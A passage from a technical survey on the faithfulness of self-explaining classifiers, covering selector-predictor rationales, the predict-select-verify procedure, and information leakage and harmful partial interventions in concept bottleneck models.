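A selection can look sensible and still hide the reason for the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short", which a model wrongly classifies as negative. Suppose that "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data, while "disappointed" is a weaker sign because people also write "not disappointed". Suppose too that the selector has learned from examples in which people marked the relevant words, which the *ERASER* benchmark also provides. People rarely mark "Iran" as a reason for disliking a film, so the selector picks "disappointed" even though it classified the review as negative because of "Iran".

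An invented example shows why the predictor relies on the selector's choice of words. Suppose "disappointed" occurs in 60 negative and 40 positive reviews. If the predictor received the word from one of these reviews at random, the chance that the review was negative would be only 60%. But if the selector passes the word on in 57 of the negative reviews and only 2 of the positive ones, 57 of the 59 reviews in which the predictor receives it are negative, or 97%. The word is now a reliable sign of a negative review because the selector has already sorted the reviews.

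Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. The predictor did use "disappointed" in its ordinary sense. But replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction to positive, and no reader could learn this from the highlight. To the reader, the model would appear to have made an understandable mistake about one ambiguous word.

Their second example is a long, mixed review of a book holder. One imaginary model highlights only the word "nice" and predicts "positive", while another highlights passages for and against the product and makes the same prediction. Because the first model highlights only "nice", its selector must have evaluated the review before choosing that word. A customer who claims that the model ignored the product's sturdiness cannot check this, because the sturdiness may have influenced the choice of "nice".

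*Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu's doctoral thesis, gives a simpler case and an easy test. A model scores the phrase "very good" as 1 but selects only "very", and it scores "not good" as −0.8 but selects only "not". Both scores depend on "good", which neither explanation includes. The test feeds the selected words back into the whole model, including the selector, and checks that the output stays the same. When this model receives "very" alone, it selects nothing and returns 0 instead of 1. The test should also catch many codes based on position, since a selector given only the word "the" has almost no information about the original class. It would probably miss the dominant selector, because that selector would also classify a review consisting only of "disappointed" as negative.

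### What readers take a highlight to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg also compared selector-predictor models with similar models that read the full text, and found that selection usually increased the number of errors. For the 2016 model, the increase ranged from 7% to 160% on nine datasets. These figures are relative, so a rise from 5 errors per 100 texts to 6 counts as 20%. The compared networks were also not always of the same type. To Jacovi and Goldberg, the increase suggests that the models are doing something different from people, who can mark the reasons for a decision without deciding any worse.

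They argue that the usual definition of faithfulness is missing a component. Drawing on social science, they divide an explanation of behaviour into causal attribution, which states what led to what, and social attribution, which supplies a purpose. When people hear that a model selected some words and then predicted from them, they assume the selection had a purpose. Aligned faithfulness requires the causal account to be true and the model to behave as that purpose implies.

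A reader could reasonably take a highlight to be either a summary, chosen before any decision is made and containing all the information the decision will need, or evidence, chosen to support a decision already made. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that selector-predictor models guarantee neither, because a model that appears to select and then predict may actually predict, select and predict again. If the selector has already predicted the answer, the highlight is not a proper summary. Nor is it evidence for that earlier prediction if the model is officially described as making no decision before the selection.

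They reject the obvious fix of training models to produce highlights that people find convincing, because a plausible explanation can disguise a wrong decision. In the Iran example, training the selector to imitate human highlights hides the real cause.

### Predict, select, verify

Jacovi and Goldberg propose to make the decision first and to be open about it. Their procedure, called predict-select-verify, has three steps:

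1. The predictor p reads the full text x and outputs a class, ŷ = p(x).
2. A selector chooses some words of the text as evidence for ŷ.
3. The predictor reads only those words. The selection is valid only if the predictor outputs ŷ again.

The predictor makes its decision from the full text before the selector chooses the highlight, so the selector can't influence the decision or reduce its accuracy. The highlighted words alone are guaranteed to lead the same predictor to the same class, but they may not include everything the predictor used.

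Many selections will pass the verification, including useless ones such as the single word "nice". To find informative ones, Jacovi and Goldberg let the user ask why the model chose one class and not another. The user marks words that seem to support the other class. If the predictor does not choose that class from the marked words, the user learns that the model does not treat them as evidence for it. If it does, a search finds the smallest number of extra words needed to restore the original decision. In one test, a model misclassified a business report about faulty Siemens telephones as science and technology. It classified the article correctly when the headline was removed. Adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" restored the error, so a developer would know which words to investigate.

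Jacovi and Goldberg state that this procedure makes Trojan explanations and dominant selectors impossible, because the selector runs too late to cause the decision. This is true, but a version of the Iran problem can still occur. A predictor given the whole review may output "negative" because of "Iran", and would also output "negative" if given only "disappointed". The selector can then highlight "disappointed", and the verification will succeed. The highlight correctly shows what the predictor treats as evidence, but a reader may still mistake it for the reason behind the decision. The contrastive search could reveal the real cause if a user thought to mark every word except "Iran".

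Predict-select-verify removes the explanation bottleneck. The prediction is no longer based only on the selected words, so any word in the text may have influenced it. Jacovi and Goldberg still call the highlights faithful by construction, but they mean faithful to the method's three stated steps.

### One word for positive, two for negative

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021), by Yiming Zheng, Booth, Shah and Zhou at MIT, shows that a selector-predictor model can completely hide an ordinary black box. In the paper's construction, a classifier c′ reads the whole text and predicts "positive" or "negative". A selector s′ then passes on the first word if c′ predicted "positive" and the first two words if it predicted "negative". A second classifier c learns to reproduce the prediction of c′ from the words it receives.

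For example, the invented review "The plot drags but the acting is wonderful" becomes "The" if c′ classifies it as positive, and another, "The plot is thin and the acting is wooden", becomes "The plot" if c′ classifies it as negative. The final classifier can then predict the label by counting the words. The combined model is as accurate as c′, and it satisfies the formal guarantee that the prediction depends only on the selected words. But all the reasoning takes place in c′, which nobody can inspect.

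Zheng, Booth and colleagues argue that the third network does not prevent this. The selector can pass on all the informative words along with the original cue. For the positive review, it would select "The" and "acting is wonderful", and for the negative one "The plot", "thin" and "acting is wooden". The unselected words then reveal little, so the complement predictor does badly and the selector is not penalized. The final classifier can still ignore everything except whether the second word is present. The longer selection also makes the code harder to notice, because it looks like a proper explanation. This argument shows that the three conditions permit a code, but not that training with the third network tends to produce one. The classifier gains less from a code if the informative words are already in the selection.

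They then disguise the construction by having the selector pass on the three most positive words if c′ predicts "positive" and the three most negative if it predicts "negative". For a film that a reviewer calls beautiful, moving and funny but also slow, shallow and dull, the highlight would be "beautiful, moving, funny" or "slow, shallow, dull", depending on c′. Both look reasonable, but neither shows why c′ gave one set of words more weight than the other. A single network can learn to imitate c′ and s′ together, and the model then has the same two parts as any other selector-predictor model.

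Zheng, Booth and colleagues therefore argue that people must also understand the selector, so that they can recognise the hidden classifier and reject the model.

### Changing a word without changing the meaning

An understandable selector should at least behave predictably when a sentence changes slightly. Zheng, Booth and colleagues tested the 2016 model and the later model of Bastings and colleagues for this, using the film-review sentences with five grades. Both models selected a little under a quarter of the words. The later model graded 47.3% of the test sentences correctly, and the 2016 model graded 43.3% correctly.

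The researchers replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time. They hid the word, used BERT to generate 30 words to fill the gap, and kept only those that a dictionary listed as synonyms of the original. In "A pleasurably jacked-up piece of action moviemaking", for instance, "piece" became "slice". Five graduate students checked 100 of these changes. They judged that the sentiment stayed the same in 91, and that in all 91 the original highlight still supported the prediction.

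The researchers then looked only at changes that left the model's prediction the same:

| | 2016 model | Bastings and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection changed | 22.6% | 33.5% |
| Exactly one word added or dropped | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| Share of added or dropped words that were the replaced word itself | 78.3% | 29.6% |

In the 2016 model, most of the differences concerned the replaced word, which is not very surprising because two synonyms rarely have exactly the same strength. In the later model, more than 70% of the differences concerned other words, often five or more words away. This model can also select words partially, and the researchers counted any word with a value above zero as selected. Some of the extra changes may be words that entered or left the selection with only a partial weight. The changes were spread over most sentences instead of a few difficult ones, and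 selections of nouns and verbs changed more often than those of adjectives and adverbs.

To test whether people could learn the pattern, the researchers showed graduate students with machine-learning experience ten examples of sentences and their selections before and after a change. The students then had to pick the model's real selections from two options in 20 new cases. Together they were right on 45 of 80. Guessing alone would produce a score at least this high about one time in six, so this is not good evidence that they learned the pattern. Some said they used grammar or unusual words as clues but also guessed a lot.

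These experiments don't show that either model used a code. A sentence may contain several sets of words that are each enough for the prediction, and a model that switches between them could still report its input correctly every time. Ten examples are also few for learning how a network selects words. The results do show that people who can see which words the selector chose can't assume they know why it chose them.

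### Evidence before or after the decision

Both groups trace the problem to a selector that can make the decision itself without this being visible. Jacovi and Goldberg propose making the decision before selecting the words, while Zheng, Booth and colleagues propose selecting first, using an "unbiased evidence collector" that highlights everything relevant and leaves the decision to the classifier.

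They also object that predict-select-verify gives the predictor sentences full of gaps. These inputs are unfamiliar to the predictor, which could make the verification arbitrary. Post-hoc methods that blank out words have the same problem. Hase, Xie and Bansal add in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) that a model's response to such inputs depends largely on its starting weights and training settings, although the explanation is supposed to show what the model learned from data.

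To address this, Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training text, with the same label, in which only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words remained. The resulting models handled missing words much better but lost an average of 0.7 points of accuracy across six datasets. Jacovi and Goldberg had already done something similar by adding randomly highlighted texts when they trained their predictor, which was based on a model that had learned language by filling in gaps. The objection therefore applies fully only to predictors without such training. But the training weakens the promise that models can explain themselves without losing accuracy, because the predictor has to learn to read fragments as well as full texts.

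An explainer that chooses its evidence after the decision can still encode the answer in its choice of words. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, trained an explainer to send a few words to a simple reader, which had to predict the decision of a separate classifier. Since the explainer and the reader learned together, they could have settled on a trivial code. To prevent this, Treviso and Martins banned very common words such as "the" from the messages and limited how often the explainer received the classifier's decision, to 20% of the time by the end of training. Banning common words would not stop a code made of colour words. Predict-select-verify is safe from such codes only if the predictor does not train on the selector's choices.

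The choice between the two orders depends on what a user needs to know. Predict-select-verify gives the user full-text accuracy and a tested claim that certain words are enough for the decision, but no assurance that the other words played no part. Selecting first gives that assurance for the final predictor, but it is of little use unless people also know that the selector did not decide the case.

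Jacovi and Goldberg accept that a selector could produce a true summary if it had no access to the task during training, but say that no existing model has this property. FRESH does not qualify, because its importance scores come from a classifier trained on the same labels. A rule that always keeps the first and last sentences would qualify, because its choice cannot depend on the answer. But it would miss any decisive sentence in the middle of a review, so using a selector that cannot give away the answer would probably reduce accuracy.

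## Concept bottlenecks and the information that leaks through them, 2020 to 2026

A selector can turn its choice of words into a code partly because nobody specifies which words it should choose. A concept bottleneck model is more constrained, because people decide in advance what each number in the explanation should mean. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and tested it on two tasks.

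One task was to grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 X-rays that radiologists had assessed for ten properties, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify the species in the CUB bird photographs using 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as a red wing. With self-explaining neural networks, readers had to guess what a learned concept stood for, but here every concept comes with a name and labelled examples.

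### From image to concepts to answer

The model has two parts. A network g turns the image x into a list of concept values, ĉ = g(x), and a smaller network f predicts the answer from this list alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). Concept labels are necessary only for training. Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways:

1. In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels, and f learns to predict the answer from the true labels. The parts first work together when the finished model receives a new image.
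2. In sequential training, g learns in the same way, but f then learns from the values that g predicts.
3. In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ], where L_Y is the loss on the answer and L_C the loss on each concept.

The number λ sets the weight given to the concept labels. When λ is zero, the labels have no effect and the result is an ordinary network. A very large λ gives the same result as sequential training.

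| Training | X-ray grade (root mean square error) | Bird species (share wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. On the birds, it raised the error by 6.8 percentage points with sequential training and by 2.4 with joint training. Koh and colleagues say the joint model did better because it could modify its concepts for the task.

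The bottleneck models also predicted the named concepts more accurately than the researchers could recover them from other networks after training. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal vectors, got 9.3% of the bird attributes wrong when trained on an ordinary network, compared with 3.4% for the independent and sequential models. On the X-rays, probing a self-explaining neural network worked about as badly as probing an ordinary one.

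Concepts also offered some protection against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted birds of each species onto its own type of background for training and a different type for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint model. Many species share an attribute such as a red wing, so the model sees that attribute against many backgrounds during training.

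### Correcting a concept by hand

A user of a concept bottleneck model can change the explanation and see how the prediction changes. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a blemish on the X-ray for a bone spur, she can overwrite that value, and the model recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. They simulated it by replacing predicted values with the recorded labels, and correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

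Interventions change a number in the model, not the patient's condition. Swelling may help predict arthritis without causing it, so correcting the model's value for swelling can improve the predicted arthritis grade even if treating the swelling would not affect the arthritis.

After all ten corrections, the independently trained model had the lowest error, because its predictor had learned from true concept values. Without any corrections, it did slightly worse than the others. Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model on the X-rays with a λ of only 0.01. When they replaced its predicted concept values with the true ones, its error rose slightly. The predictor had evidently learned to use something in the predicted values other than the named concepts.

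The corrections on the bird data are harder to interpret. Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow received the label "black wings". A simulated correction therefore uses the species' label, and can give the model information about the species that no observer would have got from looking at that particular bird. Koh and colleagues corrected only attributes of visible body parts, but still describe the results as optimistic.

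### How one "yes" can mark two species

Most concept bottlenecks pass on probabilities or similar scores, not plain yes-or-no answers. In this invented example, a model has only the concept "red wing" and must tell four equally common species apart:

| Species | Wing | Tail | Predicted probability of a red wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | long | 0.9 |
| 2 | red | short | 0.6 |
| 3 | not red | long | 0.4 |
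| 4 | not red | short | 0.1 |

If we round the probabilities, the concept prediction is correct for every bird. Someone who knew only the true wing colour could name the species half the time, but the predictor f can name it every time because each species has its own probability. Species 1 and species 2 both get the label "red wing: yes", so a reader cannot tell from the label why the model distinguishes them.

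This extra information is called leakage. The explanation is causally faithful because the prediction depended only on this variable, but it is not semantically faithful because the variable also encodes the length of the tail. The difference between 0.6 and 0.9 encodes information in the same way as a selector's choice between one word and two.

### The experiments of 2021

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for such a surplus in the X-ray models. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts and compared each with a predictor given that concept's true value. If the bottleneck carried only the concept, the models should have done no better than this predictor. The table shows the root mean square errors for three of the concepts and for all ten together.

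| Model | Concept 1 | Concept 5 | Concept 10 | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The tenth concept predicts the grade poorly, with an error of 0.80 even when its value is correct. Yet the joint model reached an error of 0.44 with this concept alone, almost as low as its error with all ten. It must have encoded most of its information about the knee in a number named after a single property. The other two models stayed much closer to the true concepts, so Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training and suggested that independent training might be the only sound option.

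Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps to see which pixels affected each bird attribute. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg, even in the independently trained model. They suspect that saliency methods may be unsuitable for this purpose. The labels could also explain the maps, because if all birds of a species have the same leg colour in the data, a network can recognise the species from its head and infer the leg colour.

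Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage does not require joint training. They removed all 4s and 5s from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct value of both was "no" for every remaining image. They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict whether a digit was odd or even from the first network's two concept probabilities. The second network was right 69% of the time, whereas the true concept values would have allowed only guessing, at 50%.

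The first network was trained without the odd-or-even labels, so nothing in its training rewarded encoding that information in its outputs. But each probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and different digits lie at different distances from it, so the second network could learn to tell odd from even using these probabilities. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

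In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues gave a joint model too few concepts. They generated data from three independent yes-or-no properties, and the answer was "yes" when at least two were true, but the model had concepts for only two of the properties. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting half. The two known properties settle the answer only when they agree. Otherwise the answer depends on the missing property, so the best possible AUC from the two true values is 0.875. The model scored 0.999, and either of its two concept values could predict the missing property with an AUC of about 0.75.

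Even a model with all three concepts mixed them up, as each concept's value also predicted the other two properties with an AUC above 0.6. One concept therefore looked more important to the answer than it was in the rule that generated the data. A doctor could be misled in the same way by a model for Parkinson's disease, because its value for "increased tremors" may predict the disease well even if increased tremors themselves do not.

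Mahinpei and colleagues also tested concept whitening, which removes correlations between the parts of the internal vector that stand for different concepts. They could still predict every concept from every part, because uncorrelated variables can depend on each other.

### Rounding the values and adding a second route

The obvious way to stop leakage is to round each concept's probability to 0 or 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were designed to contain no information about the answer. With probabilities in the bottleneck, the predictor still reached high accuracy, through leakage alone. With the rounded values, called hard concepts, accuracy fell to near 50%, the level expected from guessing.

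But rounding also discards useful information about uncertainty. If a radiologist is 60% sure of a bone spur, a hard concept records the same "yes" as it would for near certainty. To keep some of this information, the paper used a network in which random parts are switched off on each run, so that its outputs vary slightly, and averaged the rounded predictions. Accuracy stayed near 50% on the uninformative concepts and rose again on tasks where uncertainty about the concepts mattered.

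Havasi and colleagues also proposed a hard concept bottleneck in 2022, which Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) describe in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* as an ad-hoc limit on information. In an extended version, the model predicts the concepts one after another, taking the earlier ones into account. If black wings usually go with a black tail, for example, the model can use its decision about the wings to help predict the tail.

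Hard concepts work badly when the concept list leaves out something important, as most lists do. Havasi and colleagues therefore added a side channel, which passes other information from the image to the predictor. Koh and colleagues had already considered this and noted that the side channel may contain the same concept a user is trying to correct, in which case the correction changes only one of two copies.

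A side channel doesn't necessarily keep other information out of the named concepts either. In their experiment with three properties, Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed value to the bottleneck, hoping it would encode the missing property. It did so in only some runs, and sometimes it also encoded information about the two named properties.

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep the side channel but train the model to rely on it as little as possible. They also specify which concepts may influence which answers, and cut all other connections. In a classifier for clothes, "T-shirt" depends directly only on the concept "tops". This prevents the model from using a concept about shoes to recognise a T-shirt, but "tops" could still carry information beyond what its name suggests if it reaches the predictor as a probability.

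### Why random concepts can work

A long list of concepts can leak information about the input even when the concepts mean nothing. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of digit images, and the concept probabilities leaked more information as the number of concepts grew. Even when the values were rounded to 0 or 1, a modest number of random concepts revealed more about the images than expected. Ten such values can form 1,024 different patterns, so rounding limits what a single concept can reveal much more than what a long list can.

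The problem is greatest in models that need no concept labels. These use a network such as CLIP, which maps images and phrases to vectors in the same latent space. The model scores each concept by comparing its name's vector with the image's, and a linear layer predicts the class from the scores. Wang and Paschke (2026) report in *Concept Flow Models* that such a model may rely on "doors" or "body paint" to recognise a cat. They cite two earlier studies in which random concepts kept accuracy high once there were nearly as many concepts as dimensions in the image vector.

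Linear algebra explains this result. Suppose an image vector has only two numbers, 3 and 1. Let the first concept score be their sum, 4, and the second their difference, 2. Half the sum of the scores is 3, and half their difference is 1, so the scores contain the whole vector. A linear layer can recover it whether we call the two concepts "whiskers" and "paws" or "doors" and "body paint". Likewise, scores for 512 concepts with random directions almost certainly preserve everything in a vector of 512 numbers.

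Wang and Paschke therefore limit how many concepts each decision can use. They arrange the classes in a tree and give every branching point its own short list of concepts. Apart from a learned correction, the probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, so two steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. They report that this model is as accurate as models that use all concepts at once and gains less accuracy from random concepts. The limit reduces leakage's opportunities, but it doesn't show that a concept on the path means what its name suggests.

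### Leakage in bits

The simplest measure of leakage is surplus accuracy. Kalampalikis and colleagues take the model's accuracy, subtract the best accuracy achievable with the true concepts, and count negative results as zero. The model with four species would score 100 − 50 = 50 percentage points. But nobody knows the best possible accuracy exactly, except in artificial data.

Parisini and colleagues proposed measures based on mutual information in 2025. The mutual information I(A;B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms of leakage in these terms. Let Cᵢ be the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ the model's value for it, and Y the answer:

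- Concept-task leakage occurs if I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y), which means that the model's value reveals more about the answer than the concept does.
- Inter-concept leakage occurs if I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ), which means that the model's value reveals more about another concept than the true value does.

In the example, identifying one of four equally common species takes 2 bits. The true wing colour halves the possibilities, which provides 1 bit, but the predicted probability provides both bits. The concept-task leakage is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If the model also had a concept for long tails, the true wing colour would provide no information about it, but the predicted probability for "red wing" would determine it completely, so the inter-concept leakage would also be 1 bit.

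These differences compare how much information the values carry, not what that information describes. If the value named "red wing" recorded only the length of the tail, it would provide 1 bit about the species, as the true wing colour does, and concept-task leakage would be zero. Inter-concept leakage would reveal the problem only if tail length were on the list of concepts. In real models, the values are also continuous and often have many dimensions, so researchers can only estimate the mutual information.

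### A near-perfect score for a model that bypasses its concepts

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of robot drawings in which the correct rule is known. Each robot belongs to one of two types, depending on features such as the shapes of its head and feet. The researchers can choose which features appear among the concepts. For the leakage test, they used a list like one human annotators might compile from the training drawings, which contained only six of the ten kinds of foot.

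They compared the standard concept bottleneck with three later designs. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. Probabilistic concept bottlenecks represent it by a probability distribution over vectors. Energy-based concept bottlenecks use the same encoding of the image both to detect the concepts and to predict the answer. The scores average the differences in information over all concepts or pairs of concepts, and a score of zero should mean no leakage.

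| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

Until somebody corrects a concept, the energy-based model predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. The concepts carry no extra information because the answer doesn't pass through them, so the model appears almost free of leakage. The leakage measures test what the concept values contain, and they are valid only if the prediction depends on those values. In this model it doesn't, so the displayed explanation isn't even causally faithful. The scores come from a single training run, but the bypass is part of the model's design.

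A different test from the same benchmark does reveal the problem. Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" each model's concept predictions by rounding them to 0 or 1. This would not change the final prediction of a model that used its concepts only as yes-or-no statements. In the example with four species, however, rounding 0.6 to 1 would change the prediction from species 2 to species 1. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots whose concepts the procedure selected for correction. CLIP supplied the labels for the automatically labelled concepts.

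| Concepts | Model | With its own rounded answers | With the labels of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those of the true rule | Standard | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Those of the true rule | Concept embedding | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Those of the true rule | Energy-based | −11.2 | −1.6 |
| Automatically labelled | Standard | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Automatically labelled | Concept embedding | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| Automatically labelled | Energy-based | −44.5 | −43.2 |

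With automatically labelled concepts, the energy-based model lost about 44 points whether it received its own concept predictions or the recorded labels. Any correction makes the model predict from the concepts instead of the image, and these concepts were of little use. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that all the models relied on leakage when CLIP had supplied the labels. However, the test's rounding also removes genuine uncertainty, which may account for part of a loss.

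Similar losses appeared on real photographs. On 25 species from CUB, a model with automatically labelled concepts named 84.8% of the birds correctly, but 44.5% after researchers corrected every concept to its true value. The same correction improved a model trained on human labels from 39.6% to 70.6%. These bird results come from one training run. On images of skin lesions, where results were averaged over several runs, corrections also helped only the model with human labels.

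The benefit of a correction also depends on its source. On the robots, a simulated expert and a language model each averaged about 80% accuracy. The expert's corrections gave the standard model 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have given, while the language model's gave only 11%. The language model did no better than chance at identifying whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

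### A term that limits the information

Almudévar and colleagues think the 2021 experiments exposed a gap in the training objective. The concept loss rewards a value zⱼ for making the concept cⱼ predictable but does not penalise it for containing other information. In the worst case, zⱼ could contain the entire image and still satisfy the objective. The objective therefore does not make the layer a bottleneck in the information-theoretic sense, even if the layer looks narrow.

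This also makes corrections arbitrary. To set "red wing" to "yes", someone has to choose a value for zⱼ, but many values mean "yes", and each carries different extra information. For the bird models, Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the values seen in training for "yes" and the 5th for "no". In the example with four species, a value that high would stand for a red wing and a long tail, so correcting the wing would also set the tail to long.

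Almudévar and colleagues add a term that reduces I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information that the value contains about the image once the true concept is known. If this quantity is zero, all images with a red wing produce the same distribution of values. Their loss, written as a quantity to minimise, is

L = L_task + β L_concept + γ Σⱼ D( p(zⱼ|x) ‖ q(zⱼ|cⱼ) )

Here, D measures how much an image's distribution of values differs from the distribution expected for its concept label. For a yes-or-no concept, the expected distribution centres on +3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", and D grows with the squared distance from this centre.

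A sigmoid function turns raw values of 2.20 and 0.41 into the probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. With the standard deviation of 1 that Almudévar and colleagues use, D is half the squared distance between the raw value and +3, or about 0.32 for the first and 3.37 for the second. The penalty pulls both raw values towards +3 and removes the difference between species 1 and species 2. Noise added to these values during training makes any small remaining difference harder to use.

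The penalty cannot remove every difference if the images are ambiguous. If an image leaves a 60% chance that the wing is red, the expected penalty is lowest at a value of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6. If one species often hides its wings, its values will tend to be closer to zero than those of other species, and the predictor could still learn from this. Almudévar and colleagues report that their models come closer to a true bottleneck and respond better to corrections than the alternatives they tested.

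### The case for leaving some leakage in

A model that knows only that a bird's wing is red cannot distinguish between two species that both have red wings. This limitation is central to Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of leakage. A concept list is complete if the image adds almost no information about the task label beyond what the concepts provide, or I(Y;X|C) ≈ 0. Lists are usually incomplete because labels are expensive and nobody can predict every property a future task will need. A list without "scales" makes it hard to recognise reptiles. In experiments with progressively shorter lists of bird attributes, performance fell most for independently trained models, which leak least.

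Espinosa Zarlenga also questions the evidence of harm. Many papers claim that leakage makes a model uninterpretable without defining interpretability measurably. Researchers usually measure whether the answers are accurate, whether the concepts are accurate, and whether the answers improve as people correct more concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a leaky model can do well on all three if training also minimises the error that remains after all the concepts are set to their true values. Leakage that passes this test is called benign. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information may include misleading correlations, but regards these as a problem of neural networks in general.

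Another reply, which seems less convincing, is that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain a prediction, whether or not the model leaks. A leak-free model that used only wing colour would be wrong about half the birds, but a reader could still work out its answer from the colour, which they couldn't do with a leaky model.

The two sides have different users in mind. Mahinpei and colleagues are concerned about people who read an explanation to learn something, such as a doctor who wants to know whether tremors predict Parkinson's disease or an auditor who wants to know what a decision depended on. For these readers, a concept value that encodes more than its label makes the explanation false. Espinosa Zarlenga has in mind an expert who works with the model on individual cases, such as a radiologist who tells it that an X-ray shows bone spurs and expects a more accurate grade. This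 user needs accurate answers and useful corrections, and may not mind if the rest of the computation remains opaque. Almudévar and colleagues want to serve both users, since they expect corrections to be more reliable when concepts carry less extra information.

Leaked information isn't always useful, even for accuracy. In the test drawings, 40% of the robots had a kind of foot that was missing from both the training data and the list of concepts. A probe trained on some of these robots could read the shape of their feet from the concept embedding model's vectors with at least 99% accuracy. A probe trained on robots with familiar kinds of feet reached only 30% to 90%, depending on the training run. The missing information had leaked into the vectors, but in a form that the predictor had not learned to use. With this list of concepts, no design did better than an ordinary network, even with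 perfect corrections.

### When a partial correction does harm

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, October 2026) examines the claim that matters most to the expert using such a model, that corrections improve its answer. The paper also finds the earlier conditions for benign leakage too weak.

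A model may have hundreds of concepts, and a busy expert will probably check only a few. Suppose a simple model grades a knee by counting two findings, bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The patient has spurs but no narrowing, so the correct grade is 1. The model misses the spurs and wrongly reports narrowing, so it also arrives at 1. If the radiologist corrects only the spurs, the model counts two findings and changes its grade to 2. If she corrects both, the grade returns to 1. Training that tests the model only after all corrections would not reveal that correcting one finding can make the grade wrong.

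Verghese and colleagues define the harm of correcting a set S of concepts as η(S) = R_S − R_∅, where R_S is the average loss after the correction and R_∅ the average loss without any. A positive value means correct information from a person made the model worse. They study models with a side channel Z, for which the earlier work had set two conditions. Sufficiency requires Z to contain everything about the answer that the concepts leave out. Localisation requires the information about each named concept to be in that concept's value and not spread over Z.

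A model can provably satisfy localisation exactly and sufficiency to any desired precision, yet correcting its concepts can still increase its error by any amount. For any error rate p below one half and any number n, there is a case in which the model mistakes the concept with probability p, sufficiency is off by only −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), and correcting the concept increases the average squared error by at least np. With p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, sufficiency is off by about 0.08 bits, but the error rises by at least 10. This happens because the predictor has learned to combine a faulty concept with the side channel. When a person corrects the concept but leaves the side channel unchanged, the predictor's learned rule no longer applies to the combination.

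The theorem shows that the two conditions cannot guarantee safe corrections, but it does not show that harm is common. The harm can be unlimited only because squared error has no upper bound. In experiments, Verghese and colleagues found more harm when the concept list was less complete. Training for the case where all concepts are correct reduced harm in that case but did not reliably prevent it when only some concepts were corrected.

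They therefore add a second training term that penalises any rise in the loss as concepts are corrected one by one. Ideally, R_{S∪{i}} ≤ R_S would hold for every set S of corrected concepts and every further concept i. Ten concepts have 1,024 possible sets, but 112 have about 5 × 10³³, too many for any program to check. Verghese and colleagues report that the two terms together made harmful partial corrections substantially rarer and less severe, with little change in accuracy. This directly helps the radiologist who corrects a bone spur, but not the doctor who wants to know what the value for "bone spur" contains, because the new term rewards better answers and does not limit what information a concept value may carry.

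## Prototypes that do not match what people find similar, 2021 to 2026

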